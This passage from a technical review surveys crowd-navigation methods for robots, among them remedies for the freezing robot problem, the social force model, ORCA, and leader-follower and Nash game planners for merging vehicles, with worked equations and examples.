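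Robots also stop because of faults or because they no longer know where they are. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues treat getting lost as a separate problem from freezing, since people in a dense crowd can block the robot's view of its surroundings. A robotaxi that stalls in traffic could have stopped for any of these reasons. The stall is an example of the freezing robot problem only if the planner rejected every path even though people would have made room.

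### Remedies without an explicit joint forecast

A joint forecast removes the premise that people's predicted motion is independent of the robot's plan. Several newer methods instead remove one of the other premises, which should also prevent freezing.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) keeps the separate forecasts but steers the robot away from places where it is likely to freeze. The software identifies pedestrians who are getting closer to the robot, predicts where they will soon be, and draws a zone around those positions. If the robot is about to enter the zone and come too close to someone, it turns just enough to avoid the zone or to pass behind the nearest pedestrian. The method drops the premise that every path passes close to somebody, so it works only where there is a way around. Above one person per square metre, the system hands control to a learned policy.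 Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that beyond a certain density it is hard to prevent all freezing unless people cooperate.

The Frozone paper measured freezing in simulations with a single pedestrian, counting a robot as frozen if it got stuck or oscillated for more than ten seconds. When the pedestrian started 3 metres away, walked up to the robot and stopped in front of it, three other planners froze every time and Frozone never did. One person leaves plenty of room to pass, so this tests how early a robot steers. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 40 percent for the best alternative.

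*HiCrowd* (2026) also drops the premise that every path is blocked, but it finds free space behind people walking in the robot's direction. Anyone coming the other way has to make room for the person the robot is following, so the robot benefits from cooperation without having to predict it. In tests with dense opposing flows, other planners often froze, and HiCrowd froze much less. The method needs a stream of people going in a useful direction, which was rare in the Caltech cafeteria.

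Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, blame freezing partly on a fixed planning horizon. A long horizon makes the robot too cautious when people are unpredictable, and a short one makes it short-sighted, so their system adjusts the horizon as the robot drives. Shortening the horizon limits how much the uncertainty can grow. In the earlier example, a robot that looked only 1.5 seconds ahead would still have a gap of 1.5 metres. The system also relaxes the rule for rejecting risky paths. A neural network estimates from each pedestrian's recent motion whether they are cooperative, and the robot keeps a smaller distance from those it classes as cooperative. The robot ran out of time in only 0.8 percent of trials. But the network was trained on simulated pedestrians, and real people may show cooperation differently.

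Other researchers use reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a policy among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre space, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 people per square metre. This is more than twice the density of the fullest cafeteria crowds. The policy chooses a movement directly from what it observes about the people nearby, without an explicit forecast. It also drops the rule that the robot must reject any path above a certain risk. Instead, collisions and getting close to people reduce the reward. The penalty for closeness is weaker in denser crowds so that it does not outweigh progress towards the goal.

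Zhang and colleagues measure freezing as the share of time a robot moves below a low speed threshold, and their robot did so less than 1 percent of the time. With 21 pedestrians, it reached its goal without touching anyone in 86.4 percent of trials. It reached the goal in more than 98 percent of trials overall, so in more than one in ten it got there after at least one collision. A robot can always freeze less by accepting more collisions, so a low freezing rate alone doesn't show that it navigates well. Even so, the robot's policy did better on both measures than ORCA, a standard method in which each agent shares responsibility for avoiding collisions. ORCA reached the goal without a collision in 74.8 percent of trials and froze more often, even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity.

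Simulated pedestrians may make these results look better than they are. Trautman and Patel found that one of their planners had no collisions in a simulator but was unsafe in 17 percent of runs with recorded pedestrians. They attribute the difference to simulated pedestrians moving aside too readily. Recorded pedestrians have the opposite limitation, since they cannot respond to the robot at all.

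In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy among simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian who could see the robot either took it into account or ignored it, and the policy was not told which. The researchers gradually made pedestrians less responsive during training. The policy makes no explicit forecast, but it also avoids assuming that people move independently of the robot, because their motion depended on the robot's during training.

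Shen and colleagues ran tests with 20 pedestrians whose average probability of responding was 70, 50 or 30 percent. Their policy succeeded in 99, 97 and 94 percent of trials, respectively, while ORCA succeeded in 97, 91 and 78 percent. ORCA never timed out, but its collision rate rose from 3 to 22 percent as people became less responsive.

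## Social force models as forecaster and as planner

A joint forecast needs some account of how people make room for one another, and researchers who simulate crowds have had one since 1995. In the social force model, each walker accelerates as if pulled towards a destination and pushed away from people and walls. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, stress that these forces represent the walker's own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, and that the surroundings don't actually exert them. Roboticists use the model both to forecast how people will move and to steer the robot itself.

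### The 1995 equation

The acceleration of walker $i$ is

$$\frac{d\vec{v}_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^0\,\vec{e}_i - \vec{v}_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,\vec{f}_{ij} + \sum_{B} \vec{f}_{iB} + \text{random variation}$$

In the first term, $\vec{v}_i$ is the walker's current velocity, $v_i^0$ is the desired speed, and $\vec{e}_i$ is a unit vector along the intended route. The relaxation time $\tau$, half a second in the original simulations, sets how quickly the walker returns to the desired velocity after a disturbance. The force $\vec{f}_{ij}$ is the push from another person $j$, and $\vec{f}_{iB}$ is the push from the nearest point of a wall $B$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for people inside a 200-degree field of view and 0.5 for people outside it. Random variation accounts for lapses and for ties between equally good options, such as passing on the left or the right. The full model also includes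 a top speed and attraction to friends or shop windows.

The push from another person fades exponentially:

$$\vec{f}_{ij} = -\nabla V^0 e^{-b/\sigma}, \qquad 2b = \sqrt{\big(\|\vec{r}_{ij}\| + \|\vec{r}_{ij} - v_j \Delta t\, \vec{e}_j\|\big)^2 - (v_j \Delta t)^2}$$

Here $V^0 = 2.1$ m²/s² sets the strength of the push and $\sigma = 0.3$ m sets its range. The negative gradient $-\nabla$ points the push in the direction in which $V^0 e^{-b/\sigma}$ falls fastest, which is away from $j$. The vector $\vec{r}_{ij}$ runs from $j$ to $i$, $v_j$ and $\vec{e}_j$ are $j$'s speed and direction, and $\Delta t$ is 2 seconds. If $j$ is standing still, $b$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$. If $j$ is walking, points with equal $b$ form an ellipse that stretches ahead of $j$, so people keep clear of the space $j$ is about to step into.

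*On Oscillations in the Social Force Model* (Kretz, 2015) distinguishes three versions of this force. The 1995 version uses only the other person's velocity, a 2000 version depends on distance alone, and a 2007 version uses the relative velocity of the two. Many robots use a force that depends on distance because it is simpler.

### One step of a head-on meeting

Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are 2.5 metres apart and walking straight at each other, both at their desired speed of 1 metre per second. Both obey the 1995 equation, and there are no walls. In two seconds, each would cover 2 metres, so the two lengths inside the formula for $b$ are 2.5 and 0.5 metres. This gives $2b = \sqrt{3^2 - 2^2} \approx 2.24$, so $b$ is about 1.12 metres. With $r$ as the distance between them, the push on each is

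$$\frac{V^0}{\sigma}\, e^{-b/\sigma}\, \frac{db}{dr} \approx 7 \times 0.024 \times 1.34 \approx 0.23 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The first term of the equation is zero because both are already moving at their desired velocities. Each therefore slows from 1 to about 0.977 metres per second over a time step of 0.1 seconds. By the next step they are about 2.3 metres apart and the push has more than doubled, to about 0.5 m/s², while the first term, which acts to restore the desired speed, is only 0.05 m/s² in the other direction.

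Neither has turned, because every force lies along the line between them. If the pedestrian had started 20 centimetres to one side, the first push would have had a sideways component of about 0.05 m/s², and the two would have begun to drift apart. When they are exactly in line, only the random term can make them turn.

### Two uses of one equation

To forecast, the software copies everyone's current position and velocity into a simulation and runs it forward, perhaps 30 steps for a three-second forecast. If the simulation includes the robot, the simulated people react to it. Engineers can run the simulation once for each candidate plan, moving the robot along that plan to see how people respond. This is plan-conditioned prediction, and a planner that uses it is interaction-aware. Without the robot, the same equation gives an ordinary predict-then-plan forecast in which people react only to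 one another.

The robot steers by working out the forces on itself, as if it were another pedestrian, and accelerating accordingly. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) explain in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* that people should feel more comfortable around a robot that moves like a pedestrian. The method also takes very little computation, because the robot doesn't compare candidate paths.

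A robot steered this way relies on people's reactions without predicting them. Its push of 0.23 m/s² is half of a shared manoeuvre, and if the pedestrian does not make the other half, the robot responds only as the gap closes and the push grows. It also cannot compare possible outcomes. At the end of the on-ramp, the model would push the merging car away from the car behind and pull it along its route, but it could not predict that speeding up now would lead the other driver to brake. In its basic form, the method also assumes that people respond to a robot as they respond to each other.

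### A robot that walks beside people

Ferrer, Garrell and colleagues (2017), in *Robot Social-Aware Navigation Framework to Accompany People walking Side-by-Side*, used the social force model both to forecast people's movements and to plan the robot's. Their robots, Tibi and Dabo, travel on two-wheeled Segway bases and accompany a person across a university campus. Because people may react differently to a robot than to a person, the researchers recorded more than 80 walks by 20 volunteers and fitted a separate distance-based force for reactions to the robot. With the average fitted values, someone facing the robot from 2 metres away accelerates away from it at about 0.35 m/s². Two earlier sets of values for one person facing another give 0.04 m/s² and almost zero. People seem to have started avoiding this robot from further away than they would a person, though the two earlier sets also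 disagree with each other, and the strength of the fitted force varied so much between walks that its standard deviation exceeded its mean.

The robot then used the same fitted force to avoid people. Its total force was a weighted sum of four parts: a pull towards its companion's likely destination, a pull towards the companion, and pushes from other people and from obstacles. The software guessed the destination by comparing the person's heading with the direction of each likely goal and updating each goal's probability. The researchers first set the weights in simulation. Volunteers then adjusted them with a Wii remote, pressing one button if they wanted the robot closer and another if they wanted it to head for the destination.

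In more than 50,000 simulations, the force-steered robot stayed in a good position beside its companion much more often than a robot that followed the person and stopped whenever someone else came too close. But the simulated pedestrians were moved by the same kind of force law as the force-steered robot, which probably gave that robot an advantage. In the real trials, with 41 volunteers, the robot reached the destination every time, even when people and obstacles unexpectedly got in the way. Predicting the destination improved the robot's position only slightly, but volunteers rated it as clearly more intelligent and more human-like when it made these predictions. All the real trials used social forces, so they cannot show whether another kind of planner would have done better.

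### Comfort in a corridor

Jafari and colleagues had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide and rate their comfort. The robot used either a distance-based force or one based on time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. The time-to-collision force makes the robot react earlier to someone approaching fast. With it, the robot's smallest distance from the pedestrian averaged 0.99 metres, against 0.73 with the distance-based force, and the median comfort rating was 4 out of 5 rather than 3. The robot also drove more slowly near people when using the time-to-collision force, which may account for some of the difference.

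Some volunteers also met a robot that a hidden operator drove at a constant 1.4 metres per second, although they had been told that every robot was autonomous. They were more comfortable with this robot than with either force-steered version, and rated its motion as smoother. A robot that follows a pedestrian model therefore does not necessarily move in a way that pedestrians find natural.

A second study, *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026), tested whether looking ahead would help. The robot assumed that it and the pedestrian would keep their current velocities for two seconds, and averaged the force over that time. In 200 head-on trials with ten young men, this changed the measured motion only slightly and did not change the ratings by a statistically significant amount. The averaging is a very limited form of foresight, since the robot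 still does not compare plans or predict a reaction. The robots that used time to collision also nearly stopped just before reaching the pedestrian, and some participants took this for hesitation and felt less comfortable.

### Oscillation, standstill and parameters that do not transfer

A simulated walker who approaches someone standing still may overshoot, back away and approach again. Chraibi (2014), in *Oscillating behavior within the social force model*, describes this as a fault of forces that depend only on distance, and links it to the opposite fault, in which simulated bodies overlap. Kretz found the exact condition for avoiding it. Near the stopping point, the equation of motion becomes that of a weight on a spring with friction, and the walker settles without oscillating only if

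$$4\,v^0 \tau \le B$$

where $B$ is the range of the push. At 1.34 metres per second and a relaxation time of half a second, $B$ must be at least 2.7 metres. If both people are walking towards each other, the minimum doubles. The 2000 version had a published range of 0.08 metres, and the 1995 range of 0.3 metres is also far too short. Kretz recommends the 2007 version, whose dependence on relative velocity acts as extra friction. Choosing different parameters also works, but a push with a range of several metres would make people stop unrealistically far apart.

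Robots can also get stuck where the forces cancel out. This looks like the freezing robot problem, but the robot has not judged any path unsafe, because it does not evaluate paths. *Robot Companion* (Ferrer, Garrell and Sanfeliu, 2013), an earlier study of Tibi and Dabo, reports that the robot usually escaped such points in simulation because the people around it kept moving, which changed the forces. In the later study the robot did not have this problem, which the researchers attributed to its always having a reachable destination and a person to accompany. A delivery robot travelling alone has no companion to follow, so it could still get stuck.

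Some robots slow down in a crowd even when there is a way through. In both corridor studies, the robot reduces its desired speed according to the sum of the strengths of all the pushes, regardless of their directions. With the second study's distance-based settings, and ignoring the walls, four people 2 metres away would cut the desired speed from 2 metres per second to about 0.3, even if they stood on opposite sides and their pushes cancelled out.

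Parameters fitted in one place often fail in another. Kretz lists published values from 0.16 to about 27 m/s² for the strength of the push and from 0.08 to 13.5 metres for its range. Jafari and colleagues chose their first settings in simulation, but in the corridor the distance-based robot was faster and less comfortable than the simulation had suggested. They adjusted the settings by trial and error for the next study.

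### Learned forces and crowd flows

One response is to fit the parameters to recordings automatically. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Traffic and Pedestrian Models via Neural Networks* (2026) adjusts the repulsion's range and strength, along with the forces of physical contact, step by step to match observed trajectories. Other researchers replace parts of the equation with neural networks. Neural Social Physics, a 2022 method reviewed in *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025), uses networks to estimate the pull of the goal and the pushes from people and surroundings at each time step. The equation still adds these forces up, so engineers can see which one made a simulated person turn. *STDDN* (2026) describes a related method, SPDiff, which builds the social force model into a diffusion model, a network that forecasts by gradually removing noise.

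A learned force can fit people's behaviour much more closely than a single exponential curve. But if the training recordings contain no robots, the model still has to represent the robot as a person. A robot steered by the learned force also still doesn't compare plans, however well the force fits.

Crowd-flow models stop tracking individuals. Kazemi Eskeri, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Crowd Model for Robot Social Navigation*, divide a shopping-mall corridor into one-metre squares and record three things for each: the density of people $\rho$, their average velocity $\vec{\mu}$, and how much their velocities vary, $\sigma_v^2$. From ten seconds of these maps, a neural network forecasts the next ten in about 0.02 seconds. A planner then searches for the route with the lowest total intrusion, which at each point is

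$$\rho\,\big(\|\vec{\mu} - \vec{v}_R\|^2 + \sigma_v^2\big)$$

where $\vec{v}_R$ is the robot's velocity. If everyone in a square walks at 1 metre per second, a robot moving with them at that speed pays nothing, while one moving against them pays $4\rho$. Unlike a force-steered robot, this one looks ahead and chooses among routes. However, its forecast does not depend on its plan, so the method is predict-then-plan for a whole crowd. This may be reasonable for a busy corridor, since one robot hardly changes the flow, but it leaves out the person directly in front who might step aside. The robot can still plan through a dense crowd, because crowded squares cost more but are not forbidden.

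### Dividing the effort by rule

Reciprocal velocity obstacles are another way to build people's reactions into a simple steering rule. A velocity obstacle is the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision with a person who keeps the same speed and direction. A robot that avoids this whole set makes the entire correction itself. If the person does the same, both may swerve too far, see that the way is clear, swing back, and repeat. The reciprocal version prevents this by having each make half the correction.

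ORCA, the method that Shen and colleagues used for comparison, makes the division exact. Suppose the robot and a person are on a collision course, and $\vec{u}$ is the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision within a set time. The robot may then choose any new velocity $\vec{v}$ that satisfies

$$\big(\vec{v} - (\vec{v}_R + \tfrac{1}{2}\vec{u})\big) \cdot \vec{n} \ge 0$$

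where $\vec{n}$ is an arrow of length one in the direction of $\vec{u}$. Each person nearby adds one such condition, and the robot takes the permitted velocity closest to the one it wants. If $\vec{u}$ is 0.4 metres per second to the side, the robot contributes 0.2 and leaves 0.2 to the person. When both follow the rule, they avoid the collision, whereas social forces offer no such assurance. ORCA also checks a short way into the future and chooses among velocities, though it does not plan a sequence of moves.

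The weakness is that the robot's share is fixed at half. If the person does nothing, the robot finds at the next step that at least 0.2 metres per second is still missing and supplies half of that. Even if the required change did not grow as they got closer, the robot would have made only 0.35 of the 0.4 after three steps. This may help explain why ORCA's collisions rose so sharply when Shen and colleagues made their simulated pedestrians less responsive. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* that real people in a cramped workspace often did not return a robot's cooperation either. AVOCADO, a newer variant that Jafari and colleagues describe, drops the equal split and estimates from each neighbour's motion how much of the avoidance that neighbour is likely to do.

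## Leader-follower and Nash games between robot and person

ORCA fixes each agent's share of the avoidance at half, and the social force model sets it through a few fitted constants. In a game model, the robot and the person each have a reward, and these rewards determine who gives way. The planner looks for a pair of trajectories that solves the game, usually a Stackelberg (leader-follower) solution or a Nash equilibrium.

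### Two solution concepts

In the leader-follower model, introduced earlier with the merging car, the person's optimisation is nested inside the robot's. The robot chooses its whole trajectory by taking into account the person's best response to it, $\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)$.

In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh uses this as an efficient approximation to the full game between a robot car and a driver. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as distance from the lane boundaries and from other cars. Sadigh learns the weights from people driving in a simulator.

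At a Nash equilibrium nobody leads. The two optimisations stand side by side, and each takes the other's solution as given:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*), \qquad \mathbf{u}_H^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R^*, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

Suppose the robot considers moving into the lane slightly earlier. For a leader, the resulting change in reward has two parts:

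$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The first term is the effect with the person's trajectory held fixed. The second is what the robot gains or loses because the person responds, for instance by braking. A robot computing a Nash equilibrium leaves out the second term. It may still predict that the driver will brake, if braking is the driver's part of the equilibrium, but it does not predict that driving more aggressively will make the driver brake more.

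### A merging game with four outcomes

A small example shows how the two concepts differ. The robot and a driver reach the end of an on-ramp at the same time, and each can go or yield. The first number in each cell is the robot's payoff and the second is the driver's.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Robot yields** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither player acts at random. In one, the robot goes and the driver yields. The robot would do worse by yielding too (0 instead of 3), and the driver would do worse by going too (−10 instead of 1). In the other, the driver goes and the robot yields, and the same reasoning holds. The payoffs don't favour either equilibrium.

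The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random with a set probability. If the driver goes with probability $q$, the robot's expected payoff is $3(1-q) - 10q = 3 - 13q$ for going and $q$ for yielding. These are equal when $q = 3/14$, or about 21 percent, and by symmetry the robot goes with the same probability. Both agents then yield in about 62 percent of encounters and crash in about 5 percent. Each agent's expected payoff is 3/14, less than the 1 that the yielding agent gets in either of the other equilibria.

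The choice is easier when the robot leads. If the robot goes, the driver's best response is to yield, and the robot gets 3. If the robot yields, the driver goes and the robot gets only 1, so the robot chooses to go.

That choice is right only if the driver does respond. Suppose that with probability $p$ the driver goes regardless, perhaps because of a phone or a blind spot. Going is then worth $3(1-p) - 10p = 3 - 13p$ to the robot. Yielding is still worth 1, since an attentive driver and an inattentive one both go when the robot yields. Going is better only while

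$$3 - 13p > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \tfrac{2}{13} \approx 15\%$$

A crash penalty of only 10 is also too low. If the penalty is 1,000, the limit falls to 2/1003, or about one driver in 500. A leader therefore needs a good estimate of a small probability.

### Committing to a trajectory or reacting at each step

A real merge takes several seconds, and both agents can change their plans during that time. An open-loop strategy $u(t)$ is a list of actions that an agent fixes at the start. A feedback strategy $\gamma(t, x)$ is a rule that gives an action for every state the agents might reach.

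In the open-loop leader-follower model, the robot's trajectory is fixed. It will merge whatever the driver does, so the driver gains nothing by speeding up to close the gap. In a feedback model, the robot can follow a rule under which it drops back when the gap gets small, so speeding up may work. Of the two, only the feedback model can predict that the driver will try to block the merge.

*ALGAMES* describes an extreme case in which each car's cost depends only on its own trajectory. An open-loop leader then leaves collision avoidance entirely to the follower. Replanning helps because the robot solves the game again from every new state. But each solution still treats the rest of both trajectories as fixed, so the robot never anticipates that the driver might try to change the robot's plan.

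Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, let the robot lead by only one step at a time. Every half second the robot picks an action, the driver sees it and responds, and both know that the next step is still open. The calculation runs backwards from the end of a five-second horizon:

$$Q_R^k(s, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} P(a_H \mid s, a_R)\,\big[\, r_R(s, a_R, a_H) + V_R^{k+1}(s') \,\big], \qquad V_R^k(s) = \max_{a_R} Q_R^k(s, a_R)$$

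Here $s$ is the state at step $k$, $s'$ is the next state, and $V_R$ is the highest total reward the robot can expect from a given state onwards. The probabilities $P$ come from a noisily rational model of the driver, who also looks ahead to the end of the horizon.

This calculation has to cover every state, which is impossible with a detailed model of two cars. Fisac and colleagues reduce the state to four numbers: how far one car is ahead of the other, each car's position across the road, and the difference in speed. They compute the values in advance on a grid of about 227,000 states. On the road, a second planner with a realistic car model plans half a second ahead and uses the stored value of the state it would reach as the terminal cost.

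In one simulation, the robot car came up behind a slower human-driven car. Using only the short-horizon planner, the robot accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. When it also used the stored values, it first moved up close behind the driver, which gave the driver a reason to change lanes. If the driver didn't, the robot changed lanes and overtook.

The improvement might have come only from looking further ahead, so Fisac and colleagues extended the short planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different trajectories. The short planner still failed to overtake. When the simulated driver held a constant slow speed, the robot had to brake abruptly, because at every step it had predicted that the driver would accelerate out of its way. In a difficult merge, they added the second term of the leader's derivative to the two-level planner's short-range calculations.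 The robot then moved over before passing the other car, and the two collided.

These results support the view that the problem is assuming that the driver knows and accepts the robot's whole plan. However, all the drivers were simulated, and most could correctly predict what the robot would do in the next half second. The robot's reward also favored being in front.

### How planners find an equilibrium

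Iterated best response is the simplest method for finding a Nash equilibrium. The software guesses everyone's trajectory, improves one agent's while holding the others fixed, and then does the same for the next agent. If a full round changes nothing, no agent can gain by changing alone, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium may be only local if the software checks only nearby trajectories.

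In the merging game, suppose the search starts with both agents yielding. Whichever agent the software updates first switches to going, the other keeps yielding, and the search stops, so the update order determines who goes first on the road. If the software updates both at once, they alternate forever between both going and both yielding.

*ALGAMES* notes that theory guarantees convergence only under very restrictive conditions. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-weights a fixed set of forecast trajectories for a limited number of rounds, and relies more on the original forecast when that forecast fits a driver's motion better.

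Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, replace one hard game with a series of easy ones. A game has an exact solution if the equations of motion are linear and the costs are quadratic. The software simulates the current strategies, approximates the game in this form near the resulting trajectory, solves the approximation, and moves the strategies a small step towards the solution. It repeats this until the trajectory stops changing. The result is a feedback strategy for each agent $i$:

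$$u_i(t) = \hat{u}_i(t) - P_i(t)\,\big[x(t) - \hat{x}(t)\big]$$

The hats mark the planned actions and states, and the matrix $P_i$ sets how the agent reacts to any departure from them. If the driver is two metres further forward than expected, the formula immediately gives the robot's adjustment. The strategies are an equilibrium of the final approximation, but not always of the original game.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tried the method on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. It replanned every quarter of a second and needed less than 50 milliseconds each time. When one person made an unexpected sharp turn, the robot changed its route and kept its distance.

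*ALGAMES* writes the game as one system of equations and solves it by Newton's method. The system combines the equations of motion with a condition for each agent that no small change to its trajectory would improve its reward. The solver treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint and raises the penalty for violating it until the trajectories comply. The iterative linear-quadratic method instead uses a fixed penalty, which engineers may have to retune for each situation.

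In 100 simulated merges onto a crowded highway, a car using ALGAMES joined in second or third place 96 percent of the time. A car that forecast constant velocities waited for all the others to pass in 85 percent of runs. In both tests, the surrounding cars used the same method as the merging car, so the ALGAMES car met only cars that behaved as its model assumed.

### Probabilities in place of single trajectories

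Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, argue that a single predicted trajectory per person makes a robot too assertive, because people will not follow it exactly. In their game each agent chooses a probability distribution over trajectories. Agent $i$ has a nominal distribution $p_i'$, which describes where it would go if nobody else were there, and chooses $p_i$ to minimise

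$$J_i = \mathbb{E}[\text{collision risk}] + D(p_i \,\|\, p_i')$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent departs from its nominal distribution. This particular form makes the best response easy to calculate:

$$p_i(s) \;\propto\; p_i'(s)\, e^{-\bar{r}_i(s)}$$

where $\bar{r}_i(s)$ is the expected collision risk of trajectory $s$, added up over all the other agents. The software updates each agent in turn until the distributions settle.

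Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor. The robot has no preference between the north and south sides, while the person would take the north side 80 percent of the time. The risk is 2 if they take the same side and 0 otherwise. The robot's expected risk is therefore 1.6 on the north side and 0.4 on the south, so after one update its probability of going south rises to 77 percent. The person's probability of going north then rises to 92 percent, which makes the south side even better for the robot. The probabilities settle at about 85 percent for the robot going south and 94 percent for the person going north.

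Trautman's joint forecasts had a similar effect, but they modeled avoidance as one shared decision. Here each agent has its own objective and cooperates because doing so serves that objective.

Sun and colleagues prove that the updates always converge to a global equilibrium, in which no agent could do better with any other distribution. There can be several such equilibria. If neither agent in the corridor has a preference and the risk is 4, one equilibrium has the robot on the south side and the person on the north, each with 98 percent probability. Another has them the other way round, and in a third, each agent is equally likely to take either side. The robot follows the weighted average of its trajectories, so in the third equilibrium it would go down the middle. Frequent replanning should help, since any small movement to one side breaks the tie.

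In tests on 33 recorded crowd scenes, where pedestrians could not make room for the robot as the planner predicted, the planner had one collision and never froze. A robot that followed its route without allowing for pedestrians had 37 collisions, and an ORCA robot had 15. A social-force robot had only one collision and reached its goal faster than the new planner, but it froze once. The new planner's results were weaker in a tight circle with five simulated pedestrians, where it came too close to one in 18 percent of trials. ORCA never did, but it took about two seconds longer to reach the goal.

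### Estimating how much a driver cares about others

All these planners need to know the other agent's reward, and drivers differ in how much they consider other people. Some older lane-change models handle this with a "politeness" factor, which *To Signal or Not to Signal?* describes as a weight on the cost to other traffic. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues used a related idea from social psychology in 2019, called social value orientation. It expresses the balance between selfishness and altruism as an angle $\varphi$:

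$$\text{utility} = \cos\varphi \times (\text{own reward}) + \sin\varphi \times (\text{other's reward})$$

A driver with an angle of 0 degrees is purely selfish, and one with an angle of 45 degrees gives both drivers' rewards equal weight. In the merging game, a selfish driver prefers to go first, with a utility of 3 instead of 1. A driver at 45 degrees gets about 2.8 either way and does not mind who goes first. Both orders remain equilibria in each case, so the angle alone does not determine who goes first.

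The robot estimates each driver's angle from how they move, then uses it to predict their best response. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes the team as saying that this reduced prediction error by 25 percent, which they validated on 92 merges by human drivers. Better predictions of recorded merges do not show how the same drivers would treat a robot car.

### Which equilibrium the other driver has in mind

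When a game has several equilibria, a solver may return any of them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people swapping places in a narrow corridor and started the solver from 500 random guesses. Almost all the solutions fell into three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In five cases, the simulated people passed within half a metre of each other, although the cost functions penalised distances under a metre.

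ALGAMES usually finds the equilibrium closest to its starting guess. This helps a robot that begins each planning cycle from its previous plan, because the robot will tend to keep the same order of passing. But the driver does not know the robot's starting guess.

There can also be a continuous range of equilibria within one order of passing, in which the cars just avoid each other but split the inconvenience differently. ALGAMES narrows this range by using the same Lagrange multiplier for both cars on their shared collision constraint, which the paper interprets as a kind of fairness. The shared multiplier does not determine which car goes first.

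A leader-follower model avoids ambiguity over which equilibrium to follow by letting the leader pick. Peters and Tomlin proposed instead inferring from a driver's behaviour which equilibrium they are following. In the ALGAMES tests with conflicting guesses, about a third of the 100 starts began with a mismatch and two still had one at the end. In such cases each car usually held to its own equilibrium, so *ALGAMES* recommends that a car estimate the other's choice and switch to it. This should work with a person who has already decided, but two robots that switched at the same moment would still be mismatched.

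### Drivers who do not solve games

The merging experiments by Siebinga and colleagues suggested that drivers keep a plan until it stops working. Schumann, Engström and colleagues have since built a similar idea into a detailed model of drivers in emergencies (*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, 2025). The simulated driver expects others to obey traffic norms and continues with the current plan while evidence against it builds up. The driver considers new plans only when the evidence reaches a threshold, and then only a limited number of them.

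The researchers fitted the model to human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third with the same settings. It closely reproduced when drivers responded, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out. In one simulated run at 15 metres per second, the driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead was braking, and covered 9 metres in that time. A follower who best-responds from the first instant would have reacted sooner. But the other vehicle in these scenarios never responded to the driver, so the model has not yet been tested on negotiations over who goes first.

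Game models can allow for imperfect drivers by adding noise to the drivers' responses. Fisac and colleagues found that their robot overtook when they modeled the human driver as fairly rational, and stayed behind when they modeled the driver as much less predictable. This noise can represent a driver who sometimes picks the wrong action, but not one who delays and then suddenly changes plan.

### Computing time

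Sun and colleagues compare the average time per solution for their own method, using 100 sample trajectories per agent, with times that the ALGAMES researchers measured at a simulated intersection:

| Method | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 4 ms | 7 ms | 11 ms |
| ALGAMES | 50 ms | 116 ms | 509 ms |
| Iterative linear-quadratic | 752 ms | 362 ms | 1,905 ms |

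The comparison is rough because the computers and the games differed. On a simulated ramp with four cars, the linear-quadratic method was slightly faster than ALGAMES.

How computation grows with the number of agents matters more than any single solve time. Doubling the agents makes each iteration of ALGAMES take about eight times as much computation, and each iteration of Sun's method about four times as much. According to *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), the computation in linear-quadratic methods also grows with the cube of the number of players, but only linearly with the horizon. The computation for the two-level planner's stored values grows exponentially with the number of agents, so Fisac and colleagues consider only one driver at a time.

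Sun's method is fast because it solves only one kind of game, in which people want to reach a goal and avoid collisions. It handles up to eight agents in real time on a laptop and five on a small onboard computer. A general solver can also represent racing or overtaking, but takes longer.

### Who gets to lead

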